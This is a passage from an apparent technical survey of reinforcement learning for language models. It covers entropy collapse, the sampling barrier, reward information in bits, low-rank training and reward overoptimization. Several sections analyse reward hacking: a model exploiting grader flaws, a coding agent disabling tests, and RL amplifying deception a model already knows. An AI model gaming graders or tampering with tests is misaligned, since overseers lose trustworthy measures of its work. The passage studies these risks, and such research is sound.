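The limits still provide no useful guarantee. Qi and colleagues adapted the TRPO bound to language models, with a penalty that grows with the square of the response length. For 1,000 tokens and a pass/fail reward, a total variation distance of 0.001 per token gives a penalty of about 2, twice the range of the reward. Descriptions of clipping are also inconsistent. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes it as enforcing a limit on each token's ratio, whereas *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, states that it limits only the incentive to change the ratio. Measurements by Engstrom and colleagues support the textbook's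 description.

### Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

Another restraint rewards the policy for staying random. The entropy of a policy's next token,

$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

is zero when the policy always picks the same token and $\log k$ when it chooses evenly among $k$ tokens. An entropy bonus adds $cH$ to the objective, with a small constant $c$.

Unlike clipping, the bonus changes the optimum. For a choice among complete responses, the optimal probabilities become proportional to $e^{r/c}$. For the three responses that earn 1.00, 1.01 and 0.90, with $c$ = 0.01, the optimum gives the second response 73% and the first 27%. The formula does not contain the starting policy's probabilities, so the bonus stops the policy from becoming certain but does not keep it near where it started. The bonus is also crude for language models, because most tokens make no sense at any given point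 and it favours them all equally.

Without such a restraint, entropy tends to collapse. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and coding, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures had passed 90%.

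Performance $R$ on held-out problems closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the policy is still choosing among. With $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.7, for instance, performance would be 37% at $H$ = 0.5, 48% at $H$ = 0.1 and 50% at $H$ = 0. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so $b-a$ is a ceiling. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and predicted the final performance with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. Three different RL algorithms produced the same curve.

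Their explanation starts from the policy gradient. For a policy with a separate score for each action, one step changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H\approx-\,\text{step size}\times\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\ \pi A\big)$$

Rewarding an action lowers the policy's entropy if the action is already probable and raises it if the action is rare. Pretrained models tend to give better answers a higher probability from the start, so the covariance between probability and reward is positive and entropy falls. The measured covariance stayed positive throughout training.

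Once entropy reaches zero, all the responses in a GRPO group are identical and every advantage is zero. Training then stops, whether or not the policy has found the best response. Unlike the shortfall caused by a step limit, this one can't be fixed with more rounds.

Clipping can slow the collapse of entropy. Petrenko and colleagues proved that a round can lower the entropy by at most 20% if every probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Entropy can still collapse under this limit, since 21 such rounds could remove 99% of it. In practice, ratios often leave this range, and then the proof doesn't apply.

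Petrenko and colleagues showed that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits makes the computed ratios too high on average. Good tokens then reach the upper limit too early and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late, which lowers entropy. Computing the ratios at full precision removes the problem.

### Attempts to raise the ceiling

Cui and colleagues report that ordinary entropy bonuses did not work well. They instead restricted the tokens that lower entropy most, those with the highest covariance. One method, Clip-Cov, removes the gradient from a few of these tokens, and the other, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's guide to running the methods, gives these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

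| Method | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did at its plateau. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model and its data, and a 32-billion-weight model could do better on these benchmarks than GRPO's plateau. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, because other teams saw different entropy patterns with different models or data.

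Other methods change the advantage. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to it, while Petrenko and colleagues continually adjust the advantage to keep entropy near a target. Across their runs, a policy's entropy throughout training predicted test accuracy better than its final entropy. Models that kept more entropy were also easier to train on a new task afterwards.

But high entropy alone does not make training efficient. When Qi and colleagues removed only the upper clipping limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1, entropy stayed high but training became hardly more efficient. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both limits for these tokens gave the best combination of speed and stability.

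## Whether reward training finds behaviour the model almost never produces

Loosening the limit on rare tokens helps only if the policy sometimes samples them, because the policy gradient is estimated from sampled responses alone. Until the policy samples a response, that response's reward has no effect on the updates, however large it is.

### The sampling barrier

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a written answer or a game. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each episode, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ episodes is

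$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

For a run of 5.3 million episodes, this gives:

| Probability per episode | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 10^-7 | 0.53 | 41% |
| 10^-8 | 0.053 | 5.2% |
| 10^-9 | 0.0053 | 0.5% |

An even chance of seeing the one-in-a-billion behaviour would take about 690 million episodes. One appearance may not be enough for training to reinforce a behaviour. If the resulting update raises its probability only from 10^-7 to 1.2 × 10^-7, the behaviour may well never appear again. The table also assumes that $p$ stays constant, but rare behaviours often become rarer as a policy's entropy falls.

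In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) ran a small experiment that repeatedly trained a model with 8 billion weights on 60 hard physics problems. The average solve rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but the solve rate on 293 other hard problems did not change. Reward helped with a problem only after the model had sampled a correct answer to it.

### Ways past the barrier

Partial rewards can help training reach an improbable behaviour through a series of more likely steps. Suppose a behaviour consists of nine steps, and the policy takes each with probability 10% once it has taken the ones before. The policy completes the whole sequence with probability 10^-9, so a reward only at the end would probably never have any effect. If each step is rewarded, training can reinforce the first step, which appears in a tenth of episodes. Once the policy takes that step routinely, the second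 appears in a tenth of episodes, and so on.

Training can also reward the steps separately, in easier tasks. Raising each step's probability from 10% to 90% raises the whole sequence's probability to 39%, even if no episode rewarded the whole sequence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL gives language models new abilities this way, by making them better at sub-tasks they can already solve.

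However, a partial reward can teach the model to game the scorer instead, as happened when Yang rewarded it for setting up the physics correctly.

Generalization helps too, because an update changes weights that many behaviours share. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving one required the answer to the other, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used puzzles in which models write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and write expressions with structures they had not been trained on.

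Rewarding one behaviour can make similar behaviours more likely, but this effect has limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL improved isolated mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new solution strategy. A coding agent rewarded for editing one faulty test might become more likely to disable all the tests, since the two acts are similar, but it would not become more likely to attempt a scheme that had nothing in common with any rewarded act.

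Developers can also raise the starting probability with demonstrations. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 tries. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then applied RL. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

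Hints in the prompt worked less well for Yang. They changed what the model wrote during training but gave no clear benefit over plain RL on held-out problems.

Finally, a model that reasons before it acts can reach a behaviour through its reasoning rather than by chance. Suppose that in one episode out of 1,000 it considers how its answer will be scored, and that in one out of 100 of those episodes this leads it to exploit a flaw in the scoring. The exploit then has a probability of 10^-5 per episode and should appear about 53 times in the run above, even if random variation in the model's actions would produce it only once in a billion episodes. This is probably the most important exception for capable models, and it makes the barrier hard to rely on as a safety measure.

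### What the convergence theorems assume

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proves that policy gradient ascent with a softmax converges to the best possible policy. Theorems like this seem to contradict the sampling barrier, but the proof assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. It also assumes a table with a separate adjustable score for every action in every state, and a starting distribution that covers all the states. It doesn't limit how many steps convergence can take.

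An exact gradient includes every action, however rare, but it gives rare actions little weight. With a single state, the slope for action $a$ is

$$\pi(a)\times\big(r(a)-\text{average reward}\big)$$

With two actions that earn rewards of 1 and 0 and a step size of 0.4, the better action takes about 135 steps to rise from a probability of 1% to 50%. If it starts at 10^-9, it takes about 1.25 billion steps.

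Delayed rewards can make learning far slower. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states in which learning the right action in one state takes roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. If one state takes 1,000 steps, then, ignoring constants, the state eight places later takes more than 10^15. This happens with exact gradients, at most three actions per state and a policy that initially chooses evenly among them. The chain is artificial, so it doesn't show how slow learning usually is.

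Natural policy gradient, the method on which TRPO and PPO are based, avoids this slowdown when gradients are exact. Agarwal and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of steps it needs that does not depend on the number of states. But *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, by Mei, Dai and colleagues, proves that natural policy gradient with sampled actions can settle permanently on any action, including the worst. It raises the probability of the actions it happens to sample so quickly that it stops sampling the others. Ordinary policy gradient still converges to the optimum in the paper's single-state setting, but slowly.

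Policy gradient can also fail to reach the best action when the table is replaced with a model that has fewer adjustable weights than actions. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues) gives examples with two weights and four actions, worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. In one example, policy gradient raises the average reward from about 6 through 7 and 8 to 9. If the features of the actions worth 8 and 7 are swapped, it gets stuck at 8, because every path from there to 9 first lowers the average reward.

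Language model training meets none of the conditions of the original theorem. The gradients are estimated from samples, the state is all the text so far, which makes the states too numerous to list in a table, the prompts cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, and training stops after a limited number of steps. The theorem therefore gives little support to the premise that training comes near the optimum.

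### Does selecting for reward produce a reward optimizer?

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the common argument that a model selected for high reward should be expected to try to get reward. He argued that RL reinforces whatever computation led to a rewarded action. If an agent got its reward by recognizing the exit of a maze, training strengthens its ability to recognize exits, and the agent need not think about reward at all. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their overriding goal.

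His best example concerns AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft. Suppose that a glitch gave an enormous reward for one exact sequence of 300 actions. A policy that used the glitch would score far higher than any other, but training would never find it, because even a policy that took each correct action with 90% probability would complete the sequence only about twice in 10^14 episodes. He also compared the selection argument to predicting that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. Rifles would help wolves survive, but no series of mutations leads to them.

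The AlphaStar example depends heavily on the reward being all or nothing. If the model took each required action with 95% probability, a run of 5.3 million episodes would have a 67% chance of completing the sequence at least once. A modest reward for each correct action could therefore be enough for training to find the glitch.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RL from human feedback, agreed that gradient descent does not find optimal policies, but doubted that this particular failure would occur. He argued that once a model understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to do the task. Human raters and automatic tests make mistakes, so the two policies differ on ordinary training episodes, and training can favour the higher-scoring one without the model first making a rare discovery.

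Christiano's best example was GPT-3, an early large language model. Training produced models that seem to represent what words mean, presumably because this lowers the loss, even though someone could have argued that a network tracking only statistical associations between words has no way to start doing so. He concluded that a model's lower loss is a strong reason to expect training to produce it rather than another model, but not a proof. Turner replied that supervised learning gives the network an exact gradient towards the desired output, whereas RL scores only what the agent tries.

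Turner also argued that an agent could deliberately avoid trying things. In his example, training has rewarded an agent for collecting raspberries, and a maze now contains a blueberry that gives a hundred times the reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it wants, it can stay out of the maze, and the larger reward never affects its weights. Another participant objected that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the larger reward and would go for it. This objection assumes the agent already values reward, which is the point in dispute.

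The sampling barrier supports Turner's argument about the glitch but not about grading errors. If a grader makes exploitable mistakes in 1% of 5.3 million episodes, the model could gain from them in 53,000 episodes. Training could still reinforce a narrow habit, such as flattering the raters, instead of a general aim of getting reward. The two can earn the same reward throughout training, in which case the reward doesn't favour either one.

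To help decide between the two views, researchers could train a model with a flawed grader, then tell it about a new grader with a different flaw. If the model began to exploit the new flaw without further training, that would be evidence for Christiano's view. If it kept its old habits, that would be evidence for Turner's. The two views may be closer than they sound. Turner put the chance that agents will decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward at only about 2% to 5%, but he thought it about 60% likely that they will care about reward to some extent for its own sake.

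### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more frequent?

If the sampling barrier is strong in practice, RL should mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, it solves it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

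Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Models trained with RL did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k$ = 128 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. During one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest solvable questions in one dataset and found valid reasoning for 24. Unlike RL, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

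Later studies found much the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after RL, and the base model solved all of them within 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, within 64 tries, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yang examined 20 released RL models with up to 32 billion weights. He counted the problems that each RL model solved but its base model had answered wrongly in all eight tries, then subtracted those that only the base model solved. The net gain added at most 2.1 percentage points to the average score on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that seemed to be new successes, only 5 still counted as new after further sampling and reading. Two of those came from ProRL v2, which was trained for unusually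 long, but across the models the length of training did not predict how many new problems they solved.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. Pass@256 can fall even when a model improves on some problems, if it loses more on others. They tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries and found that some became solvable early in training. Later training mostly did harm. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

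The model could have solved some of the new problems by luck, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 23% chance of being solved in 256 tries. Luck is a harder explanation to defend for a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight of its sampled answers were wrong. Its pass@256 still rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would leave no training signal on such problems, but this algorithm gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. Lowering the probability of the wrong answers raises the probability of everything else, including correct answers the model has not yet sampled.

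The gains were small, however. The full method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 30-problem mathematics contest (three more problems) and by at most 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks. RL can therefore extend what a model can solve, but in these experiments it improved reliability much more. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that whether RL finds new behaviour depends on the task, and that new behaviour is most likely near the limit of what the base model can do.

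None of this shows that RL cannot find rare ways to exploit a reward. A behaviour with a probability of 10^-6 per attempt has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, so a pass@k test would count it as absent, but a run of 5.3 million episodes would almost certainly sample it. How widely the behaviour applies also matters. Chen and colleagues sampled each training problem about 160 times, so a solution that works for only one problem has about 160 chances to appear, whereas a trick that fools the grader on every problem could appear in any episode.

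RL stops well short of the best achievable score even among behaviours the base model already produces. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found that pass@1 after training was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. A policy that always answered correctly whenever the base model could do so in 256 tries would have closed that gap.

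## How much information a reward signal puts into a model

In RL, a model gets very little information from each response it samples. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it provides at most one bit per response, however long the response is. Supervised text provides a signal on every token. This difference helps explain why RL mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do, but it does not limit how much a model's behaviour can change.

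### Counting the bits

John Schulman, the first author of the TRPO and PPO papers, makes the argument precise in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). For one episode with response $y$ and advantage $A$, the policy gradient estimate is

$$G=A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The model draws $y$ from its current policy, so given the training so far, neither $y$ nor $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ adds any information about the unknown reward function. Only $A$ does, so the information $G$ adds can be no more than the entropy of $A$, which is at most one bit if $A$ has two possible values. A larger model does not raise this limit.

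In one of the lab's experiments, a model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. By the earlier estimate, Chinchilla's training text contained about 3.4 trillion bits.

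The bits in a reward signal measure what the training algorithm receives, while bits of selection and KL divergence measure the result of training. The one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods with a single reward at the end of each episode. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it observes during an episode could learn much more from each episode.

### Why a reward is usually worth less than a bit

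A reward provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information per episode is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer and receives $-\log_2 p$ bits:

| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
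|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a success provides 10 bits, but 999 out of 1,000 episodes end in failure, which was almost certain and so provides almost no information. If one attempt in a million succeeds, 5.3 million episodes provide about 113 bits. A model that never succeeds receives no information from the reward, which is another form of the sampling barrier.

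Patel also argues from scaling laws that each tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. Raising the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four such increases, and during the first three, each reward provides less than a tenth of a bit. RL therefore works best on tasks that the model already sometimes succeeds at after pretraining.

Partial credit can make rewards more informative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports training a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool. In all three repetitions, rewarding only exact matches with the right answer gave worse results than either of two partial-credit rewards, even when the score counted only exact matches. The paper suggests that partial credit helps by making rewards vary more within each GRPO group, but it does not establish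 this.

### Training only a few numbers

If RL provides so little information, a small change to the weights should be able to hold all of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this easy to test. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to $W$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 adapter for it has one column and one row, with 8,192 numbers in total.

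Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. On two sets of math problems, rank-1 adapters for a model with 8 billion weights reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. Such an adapter has about 3 million trainable weights, nearly ten times the number of bits the rewards could provide. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

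The lab had predicted the RL result from the counting argument, so the result is better evidence for the argument than if the argument had been devised afterwards to explain it. The *Tina* project also applied LoRA during RL, to a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its models matched and sometimes beat other RL-trained models with the same base.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of trained parameters much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts and mixes them using fixed random matrices. Training changes only a short list of numbers that set the strength of each mixture, and many layers can share one list.

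Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, by training only 13 numbers in an adapter. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which can represent at most $2^{208}$ different updates, so everything else the model needed to solve the problems was already in its frozen weights or in the fixed parts of the adapter.

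The jump to 91% probably overstates how much the model improved at arithmetic. In a second set-up in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% (a figure taken from earlier work), and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Part of the first gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format. The gains on harder problems are more impressive. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

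Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The result also depends on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were in mathematics.

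The paper attributes the weaker supervised results to log loss, which treats every token of a demonstration as equally important, so the model has to use its limited capacity to learn the wording as well as the method. In RL, details that do not affect the reward vary from sample to sample, and their effects tend to cancel. The model did not write the demonstrations, however, and the paper notes that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

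### What the generalization bounds add

A short description of an update also guarantees something about new problems. If a fine-tuned model differs from its base by an update that takes $C$ bits to describe, there are at most about $2^C$ candidates of that length. Training on many problems makes it unlikely that any of so few candidates does well on all of them by luck. With $m$ training problems, the main term in the possible drop in accuracy on new problems is roughly

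$$\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2}{2m}}$$

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to a model with 4 billion weights, trained on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. It describes each complete update in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. For mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems give a main term of 7.7 percentage points in the bound on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new problems. Allowances for sampling bring the total to about 11 points. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on the trained models' improvement over the base model on new problems ranges from 9 to 51 points across the domains.

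These gains are therefore more than memorized answers. But the guarantee covers only problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems, and the tiny updates learned from the reward only indirectly. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by RL with a much larger adapter, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the tiny adapters by RL alone gave bounds about 15% lower on average. The result shows how compactly the gains from RL can be described, but it doesn't establish how few bits of reward RL needed to produce them.

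### Few bits, large changes

A little information can greatly change a model's behaviour if the model can already produce the new behaviour. Suppose a model can write fluent English and French, and answers a certain kind of prompt in French once in 1,000 times. Choosing French over English takes one bit, because pretraining already supplied all the information about French grammar and vocabulary. Yet always answering in French changes the policy by at least $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, on every such prompt, and affects nearly every word of the answer.

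A random ten-digit code contains only 33 bits, but a model that has never seen it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing it. A pass-or-fail reward would probably not teach the model the code in 5.3 million episodes, whereas one supervised example shows it all ten digits.

The same distinction applies to harmful behaviour. If a model already knows how to deceive people or tamper with tests, RL can make it do so more often even if each episode provides at most one bit. That limit offers more protection against schemes that require a lot of knowledge the model lacks.

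### Is RL inefficient?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the counting argument to estimate that moving from pretraining to RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its length, while RL provides less than one bit per episode. He estimates that an episode of long reasoning takes more than 10,000 tokens and that a task for an advanced agent may take over a million.

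Ord expects RL to produce great ability on the tasks developers choose, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pretraining grew. He also warns that his figures are limits on the available information, not measurements of how much a model learns, and that a bit about success at a task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment.

Beren Millidge centres his reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), on that last point. He points out that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining almost never does. He argues that most of the bits in pretraining concern tokens that have little to do with a given task, so they act as noise for that task, while the few bits from RL all concern success.

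His comparison of RL with fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses is less convincing, because both methods receive at most one bit per episode. He says that if the number of bits mattered most, fine-tuning should do better, since log loss gives a signal on every token, yet it does worse in practice. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information in them is that the response passed. The comparison therefore cannot show that the number of bits is unimportant.

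Ord and Millidge disagree less than their titles suggest. Millidge accepts that RL cannot teach a model language from scratch and needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. He also expects uneven abilities, because developers reward only some tasks. The main difference is that Ord treats the shortage of bits as a serious obstacle to general ability, while Millidge thinks a few well-targeted bits are enough for dramatic gains on each task.

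Zhu and colleagues tested each student in the three domains where it had not trained, and in nine of the twelve combinations the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, but training on database queries left the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the base model's. These results suggest more transfer than the narrowest reading of Ord's prediction allows, although some of the improvement may come from learning to follow answer formats.

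Millidge's reply assumes, as he says in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. With a proxy reward, the bits the model receives are about the proxy, including its mistakes. The precision that makes RL efficient at teaching a task would make it equally efficient at teaching a model to exploit a flawed grader.

### The bias towards nearby policies

Many policies can earn the same perfect reward, so the reward provides no information about which of them training should reach. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that on-policy RL, which trains on samples from the current policy, tends to reach those with a small KL divergence from the starting model.

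Researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by RL with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning. They then compared each model's accuracy on the new task with its performance on unrelated ones. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less, as Chen, Razin and colleagues also found in *Retaining by Doing*.

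To find out why, they built a small problem on which they could train a network to completion. They took a network that had learned to recognize digits and clothing and trained it further on the digits alone, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different policies could score perfectly. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, it explained 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small problem, another sign that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect.

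The advantage comes from the training data and is not unique to RL. Supervised training forgot even less than RL when Shenfeld and colleagues gave it the correct labels closest in KL to the starting network's predictions. In the science task, a method that only raised the probability of the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. This also counts against Millidge's claim that training on a model's own successes works less well, at least when the samples are always fresh.

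The paper explains the bias with a theorem for pass-or-fail rewards. Let $p$ be the starting model's success rate and $\pi_f$ the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to successful responses. Filtering makes each successful response $1/p$ times as likely, so for any policy $\pi$ that always succeeds,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{p}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f)$$

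The last term is zero only for the filtered model, so the filtered model is the closest perfect policy. It can still be far from the starting model, because the first term is large when successes are rare. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy gradient converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent, if the possible policies form a suitable mathematical family, but they acknowledge that those of neural networks generally do not. In practice, RL often puts far more probability on one correct response than the filtered model does, as in the runs that learned to output only "1". RL tends to produce a smaller KL than supervised fine-tuning on outside data, but nobody has established how strong this tendency is in the largest models.

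The bias protects better against cheating when the starting model succeeds honestly more often. Suppose a grader accepts a cheat that the starting model uses in 0.1% of its attempts. On a problem that the starting model solves honestly 30% of the time, the filtered model cheats in 0.3% of its responses. On a problem that the starting model never solves honestly, the filtered model always cheats, because a policy can earn the full reward only by cheating.

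## How true reward changes as optimization against a proxy increases

Training against a proxy reward nearly always raises the proxy. The true reward, meaning how good the responses really are, tends to rise with it at first and then fall. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed the effect with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO and a reward model that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. They varied the KL penalty to produce policies that had optimized the reward model to different degrees, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization,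 labelers liked the summaries less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with human preferences.

### A reward model in place of people

Human comparisons cost too much to map this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, whose scores defined the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion weights, against each proxy by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold scores were rescaled so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

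One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million weights scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring response was a confused description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single questions jump around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

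### The two curves

Gao and colleagues expressed the average gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n and RL respectively, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{bon}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own α, which sets the early gain, and its own β, which sets how quickly the gain erodes. (These are unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.)

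To find the peaks, set the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For RL the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

and the score there is β times $d$. The gain from RL disappears at $e$ times the peak distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL.

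The table uses made-up but convenient values, α = 0.72 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for RL:

| KL, in nats | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.81 (peak) | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 80 | out of reach | 0.55 |

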